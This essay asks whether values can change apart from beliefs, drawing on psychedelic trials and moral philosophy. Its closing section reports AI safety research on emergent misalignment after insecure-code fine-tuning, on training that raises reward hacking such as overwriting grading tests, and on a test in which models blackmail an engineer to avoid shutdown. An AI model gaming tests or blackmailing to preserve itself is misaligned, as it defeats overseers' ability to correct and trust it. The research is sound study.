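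The difference between psilocybin's effects on patients' beliefs about reality and on their political attitudes is not statistically significant, even though, at face value, only the beliefs changed. The published test for beliefs implies that the drugs differed by about 0.46 standard deviations in the expected direction. For authoritarianism, they differed by about 0.09 in the opposite direction. The gap between these estimates is 0.55, and each has a standard error of about 0.26. If the two changes were unrelated across patients, the gap would have a standard error of √(0.26² + 0.26²), or about 0.37, which puts it only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

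These papers also did not measure values directly. The authoritarianism scale mixes values with beliefs, and the patients started near the bottom of it. Agreeableness, which covers how kind and cooperative people are, is the trait closest to concern for others. It rose in both groups, and in the psilocybin group it was still higher at the six-month follow-up.

The psychological support that both groups received may explain this. It was based on acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to work out what matters to them and act on it. Such support could change values whichever drug a patient took, and a comparison between the drugs would then miss the change. The patients on escitalopram might even be the better example of one change without the other, because they became more agreeable without a significant shift in their metaphysical beliefs. However, their small average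 move away from physicalism could have been real.

### MDMA and classic psychedelics

The survey by Calder and colleagues also allows a comparison between drugs, because 14 of its 74 participants took MDMA. A week later, ratings of the importance of spirituality had risen by 2.19 points more after a classic psychedelic than after MDMA, adjusting for factors such as age and previous drug use. The average rise across all participants was 1.04 points, so the rating must have risen by roughly 1.5 points with psychedelics and fallen by roughly 0.7 with MDMA. The researchers found no such difference between the drugs for family, intimate relationships or community life.

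One possible explanation is that both kinds of drug make people care more about each other, but only psychedelics also give many of them a spiritual outlook. If so, MDMA would change values without changing metaphysical beliefs. The survey can't establish this, because it had no questions about metaphysical beliefs, and a higher rating for spirituality could reflect either a belief or a value. Fourteen people are also too few to show that MDMA, taken alone, made family more important. People who choose MDMA may differ from those who choose ayahuasca in ways the researchers did not measure. A better test would be to give the same volunteers each drug on separate occasions and ask them about both their worldview and their priorities.

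### Changes that last for different lengths of time

Most of the raised value ratings in Calder's survey were no longer significant after four weeks, whereas the shift away from physicalism in Timmermann's survey lasted six months. This difference does not establish that values fade while beliefs persist in the same people, because different people answered the two surveys and the larger survey could detect smaller effects. With the 58 people who remained in Calder's survey, an average change had to exceed about 0.26 standard deviations of the changes to be significant. With Timmermann's 122, the threshold was about 0.18. A lasting change of 0.2 would therefore have been significant in Timmermann's survey but not in Calder's.

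In the placebo-controlled trial analysed by Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues, participants rated all their changes on one questionnaire, so both changes can be compared in the same people. Twelve weeks after taking 25 mg of psilocybin, people reported a larger increase in concern for others than the placebo group did, but the two groups hardly differed in religiousness. Unless some people became more religious while others became less so, most people who became more concerned for others did not change in religiousness.

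This is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that people's reported values can change without their religiousness changing too. Their wider worldview may still have changed, since spirituality did rise and a person can give up physicalism without becoming religious. People may also have been more inclined to report becoming kinder than becoming more religious, especially if they didn't see religion as an improvement.

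### Remembering a value

Some people say that psilocybin brought back old values rather than giving them new ones. For *Psychedelic therapy for smoking cessation* (2018), Noorani, Garcia-Romeu and colleagues interviewed 12 of the 15 people from the pilot study of smokers, on average 30 months after their first dose. Five described reconnecting with values that had faded over the years, such as health. One of them, participant 427, said, "I don't think I changed my values, just remembered more of them."

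Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, take her remark as a sign that psychedelics can make people's existing values more salient instead of implanting new ones. This fits with the participants having already tried to quit smoking seven times on average. But health had presumably mattered to her all along without stopping her from smoking, so if holding a value means being motivated by it as well as approving of it, her values did change.

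Her beliefs about herself changed too. She used to hide beside her house to smoke, and in her second session she saw herself doing this while a brightly coloured vine rose up and looked down at her. She concluded that the vine was who she really was. So her case doesn't show a value changing while every belief stayed the same.

Participant 410 comes closer. She had always felt that everything was connected, and psilocybin strengthened that feeling. She now thought that smoking would pollute the universe, and she quit. A belief she already held seems to have influenced her behavior in a new way, though she may also have begun to hold it more firmly.

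Participant 424 had a similar insight. He said that people shouldn't contaminate their bodies with cigarettes, just as they should treat other people and the Earth well. Yet he never managed to quit. He may have changed his mind about what is right without becoming motivated to act on it, but his smoking isn't good evidence of that, because addiction can keep people smoking even when they sincerely want to stop.

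Three participants thought the experience could have led them to keep smoking if they hadn't already intended to quit. For one of them, it made much of everyday life, including smoking, seem trivial. That change of perspective could make cigarettes seem not worth having, or make quitting seem not worth the trouble. On this account, the participants' existing aims determined which conclusion they drew.

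These interviews are weak evidence about how values change, because the interviewer asked about several mechanisms the researchers already suspected and people were looking back over a year or more. Studies that ask people how much they have changed may exaggerate the change, but these interviews could understate it. Someone who likes their new life may prefer to see it as a return to their true self, and so overestimate how much they valued health before.

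### Changing without a metaphysical conversion

In *Naturalizing Psychedelic Spirituality*, Chris Letheby (2017) makes a more general case that people can benefit from psychedelics without giving up naturalism, the view that there are no gods, souls or other supernatural things. Like Kähönen, he argues that the drugs free attention from personal worries. He adds that the wonder and appreciation of life that can follow don't require anything supernatural.

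He cites a Swiss study of LSD-assisted psychotherapy for 12 people with life-threatening illnesses. Their anxiety remained lower for a year, although most did not have full mystical experiences. One patient said the illness no longer seemed central and that there were more important things, such as the evolution of humankind. This sounds like a change in priorities that a naturalist could accept.

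In the MIND Foundation's *Revising the self*, Letheby adds the example of the writer Michael Pollan, whose psilocybin experience met the questionnaire's criteria for a complete mystical-type experience. He came no closer to believing in God or a cosmic consciousness. Other people do convert, such as Rachael Petersen, who took psilocybin in a depression trial and wrote that it had cured her of her atheism. Pollan's example shows that a mystical-type experience doesn't always change someone's metaphysical beliefs, but the passage Letheby quotes doesn't indicate whether Pollan's values changed.

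Letheby's own explanation still relies on a change in belief. He thinks psychedelics help people mainly by letting them revise the "narrative self", meaning their beliefs about their identity and life story. He also suggests that people who lose their sense of self may correctly realise that there is no lasting self. If he is right, people's values can change while their views of gods and consciousness stay the same, but perhaps only if their view of themselves also changes.

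Even beliefs about the self can change more completely than behaviour. To illustrate his theory, Letheby quotes a woman who realised during a psilocybin session that she was "not a 'smoker'". She is participant 402 in the interviews by Noorani and colleagues. At the time of her interview, she had cut down a great deal and still called herself a non-smoker, but she smoked occasionally at parties and her test for recent smoking was positive.

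### The missing correlation

The most direct evidence would be a correlation, in the same people, between change in a metaphysical belief and change in a value. No known study reports this correlation, though one may exist. Researchers have instead correlated each kind of change with other variables, such as well-being or neuroticism.

The nearest result comes from the escitalopram trial. Timmermann and colleagues found that patients who moved further from physicalism after psilocybin also tended to agree more with statements about a unifying spiritual principle. Patients who took escitalopram showed no such correlation. But the existence of a spiritual principle is a metaphysical question, so the two questionnaires may have measured the same change in belief.

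*Embracing change*, a retrospective study of 155 people by Moreton and colleagues, looked at the fear of death, which is closer to what people care about. People whose fear had fallen more had also moved slightly further towards panpsychism. But the study also tested 12 other belief items, and 13 independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one significant correlation by chance almost half the time. Even a genuine link wouldn't establish whether beliefs and values change together in the same people, because people can fear death less without valuing anything differently.

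The researchers who ran the escitalopram trial could already calculate some of the missing correlations, because the same patients answered all the questionnaires. For example, they could check whether the patients who moved furthest from physicalism also became more agreeable. But with 30 patients on psilocybin, they would have a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.5 or stronger.

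The authoritarianism scores would be even less useful. Their published standard deviations imply that scores before and after psilocybin correlated at about 0.86. If 90 percent of the variation in scores at any one time reflected real differences between patients, only about (0.90 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86), or 29 percent, of the variation in how much their scores changed would be real. The rest would be noise, which would hide most of any connection with beliefs.

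### A study that could settle the question

A better study would vary the ideas people discuss separately from the drug they take. Researchers could recruit people who had never taken a psychedelic and randomly assign them to 25 mg of psilocybin or an active placebo such as methylphenidate, which has noticeable effects of a different kind. Before the session, half of each group would discuss the idea that consciousness is a basic feature of nature, and the other half the idea that the brain produces it. Independently of that split, half would discuss why wildlife deserves protection and the rest a neutral subject.

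The most informative results would be changes that the discussions didn't directly encourage. Suppose that, among people who took psilocybin, those who discussed consciousness as a basic feature of nature became more willing to protect wildlife, though nobody had mentioned conservation to them. That would suggest that the belief had changed the value. If each discussion instead changed only the attitude it was about, and did so more strongly with psilocybin than with the placebo, the drug would have made beliefs and values easier to change without linking the two.

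Comparing people who all took psilocybin would also reduce the problem of unblinding, because they would all know they had taken the drug, whichever idea they had discussed. The two discussions of consciousness would have to be equally warm and hopeful, since otherwise a difference in mood could look like an effect of belief. Each staff member could lead both kinds of discussion, so that their own views would not favour one idea.

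Participants would complete separate questionnaires on beliefs and values twice before the dose, to show how much their answers vary without treatment. They would repeat the questionnaires the day after the dose, then at one week, four weeks, three months and six months. Because people can misjudge their own values, researchers could also observe how participants divide a payment between themselves and a wildlife charity. They could also ask participants to predict what a friend cares about, then compare the predictions with the friend's own answers. This would show whether people who come to care more about others also understand them better.

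The study would need about 123 people on psilocybin to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation between the changes in belief and value. This assumes that the true changes correlate at 0.5 and that half the variation in each measured change is noise, which would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.25. The study would need about 200 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two discussions of consciousness.

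A study that deliberately steered participants' beliefs would also raise an ethical problem. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that anyone offering psychedelics may have a duty to warn people that their core beliefs could change. The researchers in such a study would have an even stronger duty to warn them. But the more they explained, the more easily participants could guess which answers the researchers hoped for. One compromise would be to tell everyone they would hear one of several views about consciousness, and to explain the comparison only after the last questionnaire.

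## What a joint change shows about whether caring is separable from knowing

Suppose researchers ran such a study and found that the people whose beliefs about consciousness changed most also came to care most about wildlife. That would be the best evidence so far of a joint change, but it would not show that knowing and caring are inseparable. The argument set out at the beginning reaches that conclusion only through its fourth premise, that such a change proves knowing can never change while caring stays fixed. This premise is the weakest, although the earlier ones are also less secure than they look.

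### The premises about drugs and brains

The argument starts from the claim that one dose can lastingly change both a person's beliefs and their values. A single convincing case would establish this. Adrienne, the atheist who became a Buddhist nun, may be one, although it is hard to tell how much of her change the drug caused. The claim is still plausible enough to grant for the sake of argument.

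The next premise is that the two changes have a common cause in the brain. Expectancy remains a serious rival explanation, because a wish to report growth can raise every score at once. Even if the premise is true, it helps the critic of separability less than it seems to. A fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, makes the same point about measurement. If two variables correlate only because they share a cause, they stop tracking each other when something else changes one of them.

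If psychedelics change beliefs and values through a common cause, that is a reason to expect that some other intervention could change them separately. A critic who argues that caring is inseparable from knowing needs to show a closer connection, in which beliefs and values always affect each other or are partly the same thing.

Joint changes also give little support to the third premise, that the brain has no distinct component for storing goals. Psilocybin acts on serotonin 2A receptors, which are common across much of the cortex, so it could affect both goals and information even if the brain stored them in different places. Much of the evidence about how the brain divides its work has come instead from people with brain injuries.

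### Why a dissociation counts for more than an association

After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat a string of six digits. Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a head injury. He learned new material normally, but when he heard two digits he could recall only the first. The two cases form a double dissociation, in which each patient has lost an ability that the other has kept.

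Many psychologists of the 1960s thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, which would have made a patient like KF impossible. Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* that Tim Shallice said so when he first heard about the case. Countless healthy people must have had both kinds of memory intact, but this one patient was enough to cast doubt on the accepted theory.

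Associations are weaker evidence because they have an easy alternative explanation. If a stroke takes away two abilities, they may share a mechanism or depend on separate mechanisms that lie next to each other. A dissociation in one direction also has an easy alternative explanation. Shallice's 1988 example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

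Shallice showed that a double dissociation doesn't always rule this out, even though two tasks can't each be harder than the other. Suppose two tasks depend on one system. Performance on task 1 holds up until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. The scores below are invented.

| Patient | Damage | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moderate | 95 | 70 |
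| B | Severe | 20 | 50 |

Patient A may do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, while A still outperforms B on both. Different amounts of damage to a single system can explain this pattern, even though it looks like a double dissociation. To rule out that explanation, researchers need A to beat B on one task and B to beat A on the other.

Something similar could happen with psychedelics. If one underlying change shifted belief scores at a low dose but value scores only at a high dose, people who took the low dose would seem to have changed only their beliefs.

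Later critics questioned whether even a proper double dissociation reveals separate mechanisms. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Damage to the small parts they don't share could still impair either task alone, just as two lamps can fail separately although they share a plug, a fuse and nearly all their wiring. Bullinaria and Chater trained small artificial neural networks on two tasks, then damaged them to look for dissociations. They found some, and then asked how far the results would apply to larger, more realistic networks.

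Shallice gave an example of a double dissociation without separate mechanisms. One patient might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and another might have the reverse problem, even though the cells that respond at 9 and 15 degrees belong to the same system. Davies concludes that a double dissociation never proves that separate mechanisms exist. It supports them only when they explain all the evidence better than the alternatives do.

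These criticisms weaken the inference from dissociation to separate brain systems, but not the inference to functional separability. The two patients with blind spots show that sight at 9 degrees and sight at 15 degrees can vary independently, even if the same system handles both. Similarly, a clean case in which someone's knowledge changed but their caring did not would show that the two are functionally separable in that direction, even in a brain without a separate store for goals. According to the fourth premise, no such case can occur.

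### A drug with a fat hand

A drug that changes beliefs and values together doesn't show that the two are inseparable, because it may act on each separately. Philosophers of causation call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes several variables instead of only the one being studied.

The idea belongs to the interventionist theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if intervening on *X* while holding other variables fixed can change *Y*. The intervention must not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*. If a headache pill also contains a sedative, a trial of the pill can't show whether the painkiller makes people sleepy.

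Eronen and Bringmann argue that interventions on psychological variables are typically fat-handed, meaning that they change several variables at once. Researchers can't change a single thought or feeling directly, so they have to use instructions, tasks or other stimuli. In experiments on self-control, for example, participants resist tempting food and then do a second task. They may do badly on it because resisting the food used up their self-control, but it may also have made them angry or less motivated. Psychologists can measure such states only indirectly, so they also find it hard to check what an intervention changed.

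Because researchers can assign psilocybin at random, a good trial could establish that it changes both beliefs and values. It is harder to use the drug to learn how beliefs affect values, because psilocybin also alters perception, mood, attention and the sense of self for about six hours, often in the company of an attentive therapist. Any of these could affect what a person cares about without first changing their beliefs.

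The measures, like the intervention, may be too broad to separate beliefs from concerns. Eronen discusses "impaired concentration", a symptom that can mean going blank, having intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. These have different causes and effects, so a single score for all of them does not correspond to any one thing in the mind. A "spirituality" score could easily have the same problem. A drug might change both the beliefs and the concerns that the score covers, and the score would record a single change.

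A fat-handed intervention can still contribute to a case against separability if many others give the same result. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, by Baumgartner and Gebharter, uses the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched because certain cells lose pressure. If the leaves and the cells change together in one experiment, that might show only that touch affects both. But if botanists try many ways of moving the leaves and every one also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the change in the cells is part of the movement itself.

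Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, defend a theory of this kind and explain what would count against such a conclusion. Researchers must keep adding new causes to the analysis, and a single cause that changes the whole without changing any of the proposed parts is enough to rule out the connection. The theory is about mechanisms with physical parts, so it applies to beliefs and values only by analogy. It suggests that the fourth premise would hold only if drugs, arguments, illness, education and brain surgery never changed what people know without also changing what they care about, and the psychedelic studies tried only one kind of intervention.

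### The inference in numbers

Bayes' theorem can show how much a joint change should shift someone's opinion about whether beliefs and values are separable. The probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose someone initially assigns a 50% probability to "inseparability", the view that beliefs and values can never change separately.

If inseparability is true, a study of a drug that changes beliefs will probably find a change in values too. Say the probability is 0.9, since a questionnaire might miss it. If beliefs and values are separable, the study could still easily find both changes, because the drug affects so much at once. Say the probability is 0.7. After a joint change, the probability of inseparability is

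0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56.

The person has moved from 50 percent to 56 percent. The result was likely under either view, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

A clean dissociation, in which beliefs or values change without the other, would be stronger evidence than a joint change. If the two are inseparable, a researcher who looks for a dissociation should find one only through error, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. If they are separable, the probability might be 0.6. Finding one would then favour separability by 0.6/0.05, or 12 to 1. Someone who put inseparability at 56 percent after the joint change would lower that to about 10 percent.

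With these numbers, ten independent joint changes would cancel out one clean dissociation, because (0.9/0.7)<sup>10</sup> is about 12. Ten more trials of psilocybin would not be enough, because they would hardly distinguish between the two views. Once researchers know that the drug changes both beliefs and values, they should expect it to do so again on either view.

Joint changes in beliefs and values from very different interventions would be stronger evidence that caring is inseparable from knowing. Suppose each such change had a probability of 0.9 if the two are inseparable and only 0.3 if they are separable. Each would then favour inseparability by 3 to 1, and four independent ones would favour it by 81 to 1. The case for inseparability could therefore become strong, but it would need evidence from these other interventions rather than more joint changes from psychedelics.

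The dissociations in the psychedelic studies don't justify odds of 12 to 1 either. In the earlier example with noisy questionnaires, 27 percent of people seemed to change in only one way, although everyone had changed in both. If separability would raise that figure to 50 percent, finding one such person favours separability by less than 2 to 1.

Clearer examples of knowing and caring changing separately are easy to find outside psychedelic research, at least when the knowledge is about what other people value. A person can learn that a neighbour collects old railway timetables, and so learn something about what the neighbour values, without caring any more about timetables. Conversely, drugs for Parkinson's disease can give some patients a strong urge to gamble without any obvious change in what they know about the odds.

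### Why new beliefs can bring new desires

The best-known defence of the division between belief and desire goes back to David Hume. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law summarises the Humean view as the claim that beliefs have no motivating force of their own. Whatever a person believes, they will act only if they also have a separate desire.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues from direction of fit that every reason that moves someone to act must include a desire. Having such a reason involves having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, and only desires are states that the world must fit.

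Humeans can expect some desires to change along with beliefs, because they distinguish basic desires from those that a person derives from them. Suppose a father wants his children to be healthy and learns from a test that the paint in their bedroom contains lead. He now wants to strip the paint. If a second test shows that the first was wrong, he will stop wanting to. His desire to strip the paint changes with his belief about the lead, while his desire for healthy children stays the same.

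A Humean should therefore expect joint changes whenever a new belief bears on something a person already cares about, as in the earlier example of someone who comes to believe that ants can suffer. Researchers could test this explanation by trying to reverse the belief. If the person became convinced that ants feel nothing, their concern for ants should fade. If it persisted, the drug might have changed a more basic desire, or the concern might have become a habit.

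The Humean theory can also accommodate a change in basic desires. In a common version of the theory, reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts partly from an existing one. Taking psilocybin is not reasoning, so this restriction does not apply to it. Hunger and illness change what people want without giving them any reason to want it, and a drug could do the same. It is hard to think of any result from a psychedelic trial that would refute the theory.

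The theory gives defenders of separability only limited support. It supports the conceptual version of their view, that any combination of information and aims is possible in principle, but it doesn't imply that any particular brain or machine allows every combination. Similarly, the heart and lungs are distinct organs, but a doctor may be unable to treat one without affecting the other.

### Seeing what matters

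Critics of Hume argue that some moral judgements are besires, the single states with both directions of fit mentioned earlier. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith considers such states incoherent because a single state could not both disappear, like a belief, and persist, like a desire, when a perception contradicts it. A defender can reply that there is no contradiction, because a besire needs two contents. Someone who judges that a joke is cruel represents the joke as cruel and is disposed to stop it. If she finds out that the joke was harmless, the judgement disappears. If she sees only that the joke is still going on, her disposition to stop it remains.

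Depression is a harder problem for besires. A depressed man may still judge that he ought to visit a sick friend but feel no inclination to go. Smith accepts that depression, apathy, addiction and weakness of will can all separate moral judgement from motivation, and he regards these cases as failures of practical rationality. If the judgement survives without the motive, the two seem to have been separate states all along.

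Iris Murdoch and John McDowell offer a subtler view, on which caring depends on seeing a situation in the right way. In one of Murdoch's examples, a mother thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and childish, but behaves perfectly towards her throughout. Then she begins to suspect that she is jealous and snobbish, looks again, and over time comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple and youthful. She may have learned no new fact that a stranger would recognise, yet it would be odd to treat her change of opinion as separate from her affection.

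A Humean would say that the mother has always liked spontaneity and now believes that her daughter-in-law is spontaneous, so her new affection follows from a new belief and an old liking. Murdoch's defenders will answer that "refreshingly simple" already expresses the liking, and that there is no neutral belief underneath.

McDowell argued in 1978 that someone who sees no reason to act well may lack a way of seeing the situation rather than a desire. For example, two hosts might both notice a guest standing alone, but only one sees a person who needs rescuing and goes over. On McDowell's view, the other host lacks part of the first host's understanding, not merely the wish to help. The depressed man would likewise no longer see his friend's illness as he once did, even if he still describes it in the same words.

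This answer protects the theory, but if every failure to care counts as a failure to see, no case could show someone seeing fully and not caring. Kähönen's idea of "stale" values has the same weakness. Such theories may still be right about what it is to appreciate something, but they make caring inseparable from seeing partly by how they define seeing.

### Lewis's argument about desire and goodness

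The simplest way to reject the Humean view is to say that wanting something just is believing it to be good. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that this claim conflicts with standard decision theory, in which a rational agent's desires depend on probabilities.

A woman is unsure whether she will give money to a charity and whether giving is good. She considers four cases equally likely. She then learns something that rules out only the case in which she doesn't give and giving isn't good. (A reliable friend might tell her that at least one of the two things is true, that she will give or that giving is good.)

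| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| She gives, and giving is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She gives, and giving isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't give, and giving is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't give, and giving isn't good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her belief that giving is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But in decision theory, how much she wants to give depends only on the cases in which she gives. If giving has a value of 1 when it is good and 0 when it isn't, the average value in those cases stays at 1/2. Her belief has become stronger without her desire changing, so they can't be the same thing.

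Huw Price replied in 1989 that her desire should match the probability that giving is good, conditional on her giving. That probability is 1/2 both at the start and afterwards, so the match survives. Lewis's argument therefore defeats the simplest equation between desire and belief but does not rule out looser connections. Murdoch and McDowell never proposed such an equation, so their view has to be judged on other grounds.

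### A better argument for inseparability

The critic can use these ideas to improve the original argument. Kähönen describes people as sometimes "value blind", unable to appreciate something until they acquire the right sensibility. Seeing the beauty of a night sky takes a suitable state of mind as well as good eyesight. Psychedelics may produce what the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell calls an epiphany, an overwhelming experience that reveals the value of something. Kähönen's article on unselfing opens with a quotation from Murdoch that connects virtue with "anything which alters our consciousness in the direction of unselfishness, objectivity and realism".

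Suppose that valuing a forest consists partly in seeing it as worth protecting. Then no intervention, however precise, could remove the valuing without changing how the person sees the forest. Small preferences, such as a taste for tea, might still change on their own. But the deep changes that people report after psychedelics would have to involve both valuing and seeing, because there would be no purely motivational part to change.

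In a later paper, McDowell moved from seeing to knowledge of other people's values. He argued that an outsider could not work out how a community would apply a word such as "kind" to new cases without at least imagining what it is like to have the concern behind it. Kind acts may have nothing in common that a person could recognise without understanding why people admire them. If this is right, a system that predicted human judgements well in unfamiliar situations would need more than a list of what people have approved of in the past. The critic can add that the system would have to share some of the concern itself.

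This argument is much better than one that relies on the drug studies alone, because it explains why the changes should go together. But it mostly supports inseparability in the wrong direction. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, but it may be possible to change a part without changing the whole. So if ways of seeing are parts of values, people can't come to care differently without some change in the parts, but they might still come to see or know something new without caring differently.

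Even in the direction that the argument supports, the link is weaker than the critic needs. In the theory that Baumgartner and Casini defend, anything that changes the whole must affect at least one part, but it need not affect any particular one. If valuing a forest is made up of a judgement, a feeling and a motive, as Kähönen suggests, a person could come to value it less because the motive faded while the judgement stayed the same.

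McDowell's point about outsiders also doesn't fully support the critic's view, because entering into a concern imaginatively is different from having it. A novelist can work out what would delight a cruel character, even in scenes unlike any the novelist has witnessed, without feeling that delight.

### Knowing what other people value

A more direct reply to the challenge is that the beliefs that changed in the psychedelic studies were mainly about consciousness, reality and the self, while arguments about AI risk concern a different kind of knowledge, knowledge of what people value. Someone who sincerely judges that forests matter may already be partly moved by that judgement. But a logger who wants to fell the trees has good reason to know that Maria thinks forests matter, since this fact about her lets him predict that she will object.

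A person who gives up a value can keep the understanding that came from holding it. Cal, who had considered becoming a rabbi and later became a pagan priestess, presumably still knows a good deal about what observant Jews care about. None of the studies tested this kind of knowledge. If Cal kept it, then the knowledge that matters to the argument about AI survived a drug experience and the large change in worldview and commitments that followed.

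The critic can object that this knowledge is shallow. Someone can know that Maria loves forests without appreciating what she sees in them, and perhaps only someone who shares her love could anticipate what she would want in a truly new situation. That is possible, and how far prediction can go without sharing the person's values is an empirical question. But to be dangerous, an uncaring system would only need to predict people well enough to achieve its goals, as a fraudster does. Nothing in the psychedelic studies seems to rule out a system that has that much knowledge and does not care.

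The remaining premise, that trained neural networks are integrated systems of the same kind as brains, isn't enough to support the conclusion. Two systems can both lack a separate store for goals and still respond differently to the same intervention. In the toy system described earlier, raising *x* changed both the belief and the value, while raising *x* and *y* together changed only the belief. A drug that binds to receptors across the cortex and a training process that adjusts numerical weights may differ in a similar way. Developers can also tell a language model what a particular user likes in the prompt, without changing any weights.

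The conclusion also assumes that a network whose values changed with its knowledge would come to care about people, which inseparability alone doesn't imply. In the toy system, a value that always equalled −2*b*, where *b* is the belief's strength, would be just as inseparable from the belief as one that always equalled 2*b*, but it would fall as the belief grew stronger. The neo-Nazi Europa came away from LSD with stronger convictions and a stronger commitment to them, but neither made him care more about the people he hated. To expect understanding to make a machine kind, we would need evidence about which of its values change as it learns, and in which direction.

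## Training that changes both beliefs and conduct in language models

Researchers can test directly whether training changes a language model's assertions and conduct together. They train copies of one model on different texts, then compare what the copies assert and how they behave. Assertions and conduct changed together in some experiments, but in others one changed much more than the other.

### Why training one thing can change another

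After a language model's initial training, developers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the desired answers more likely. The model uses the same weights for all its other answers, so those can change too.

Suppose researchers train a system to strengthen a belief *b*, and each weight moves in proportion to its influence on *b*. For a small step, a value *v* then changes by about

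step size × the sum, over all weights, of (influence on *b* × influence on *v*).

Shared weights allow a belief and a value to change together but don't guarantee it. In the toy system described earlier, *b* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*. The sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1), or 0, so training the belief doesn't change the value. If the value were *v* = *x*, the sum would be 1 × 1 + 1 × 0, or 1, and the value would rise with the belief.

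### A narrow lesson with wide effects

The best-known example of training that changes both beliefs and conduct is "emergent misalignment", which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on answers containing computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then also responded to general requests in toxic and harmful ways. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

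The educational control is the most informative because those models practised writing the same flawed code, so what they learned about code can't explain why only the others became harmful in general. A possible explanation is that training text is evidence about its author. Someone who competently writes unsafe code for no good reason is probably careless or malicious, and is likely to write harmful things on other subjects too.

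*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a counterpart to this idea inside the model. The researchers found a small set of directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Four unrelated training subjects had these directions in common, and the directions existed before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent.

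Adding the directions changed no weights, so any facts stored in the weights remained, although the model might have become worse at using them. This is a much more precise intervention than a drug. It also raises doubts about whether a trained network is as integrated as the argument against separability requires. Nobody designed these directions as a goal module, but they affect conduct on many subjects, and researchers can manipulate them separately. However, if they represent what kind of author is writing, they may work partly as a belief and partly as an aim, like the handshaking robot's expectation.

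Narrow training also changes some answers more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow training to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, though it still affected a test of gender bias.

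### Documents about how an AI behaves

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether training a model on descriptions of a behavior would change its conduct. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by violating its intent, such as by overwriting the test that grades a program. The researchers generated two sets of fictional documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of a model reward hacking.

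In the largest of a series of models, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the first set of documents, which described Claude as prone to it, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the second. In a separate model, Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent after the first set and fell to 2.9 percent after the second. However, the first set did not increase reward hacking in the second-largest model of the series, and the second set did not reduce it in the smallest.

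In the largest model, the documents about a well-behaved Claude reduced reward hacking, but the rate of written reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of those documents stated that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. A model could then behave well as a means of earning reward, much as the father in the earlier example wanted to strip the paint only because he believed it contained lead.

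The effects shrank after further, more realistic training, and most of the worst ones disappeared. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar result. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

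Anthropic later reported a larger and more durable effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, improvements from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers.

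Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, a kind of correlation missing from the psychedelic studies. A critic of separability could cite it, but the models had trained on different amounts of text. Training on more text could have improved both recall and conduct without either affecting the other.

In the same experiments, the models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think?" than when asked "what do you think?". Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models could describe Claude's values but had not fully taken on the Claude persona. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has released. This finding is more relevant to the risk argument than one about beliefs on the nature of reality would be, because it concerns knowledge of what someone values.

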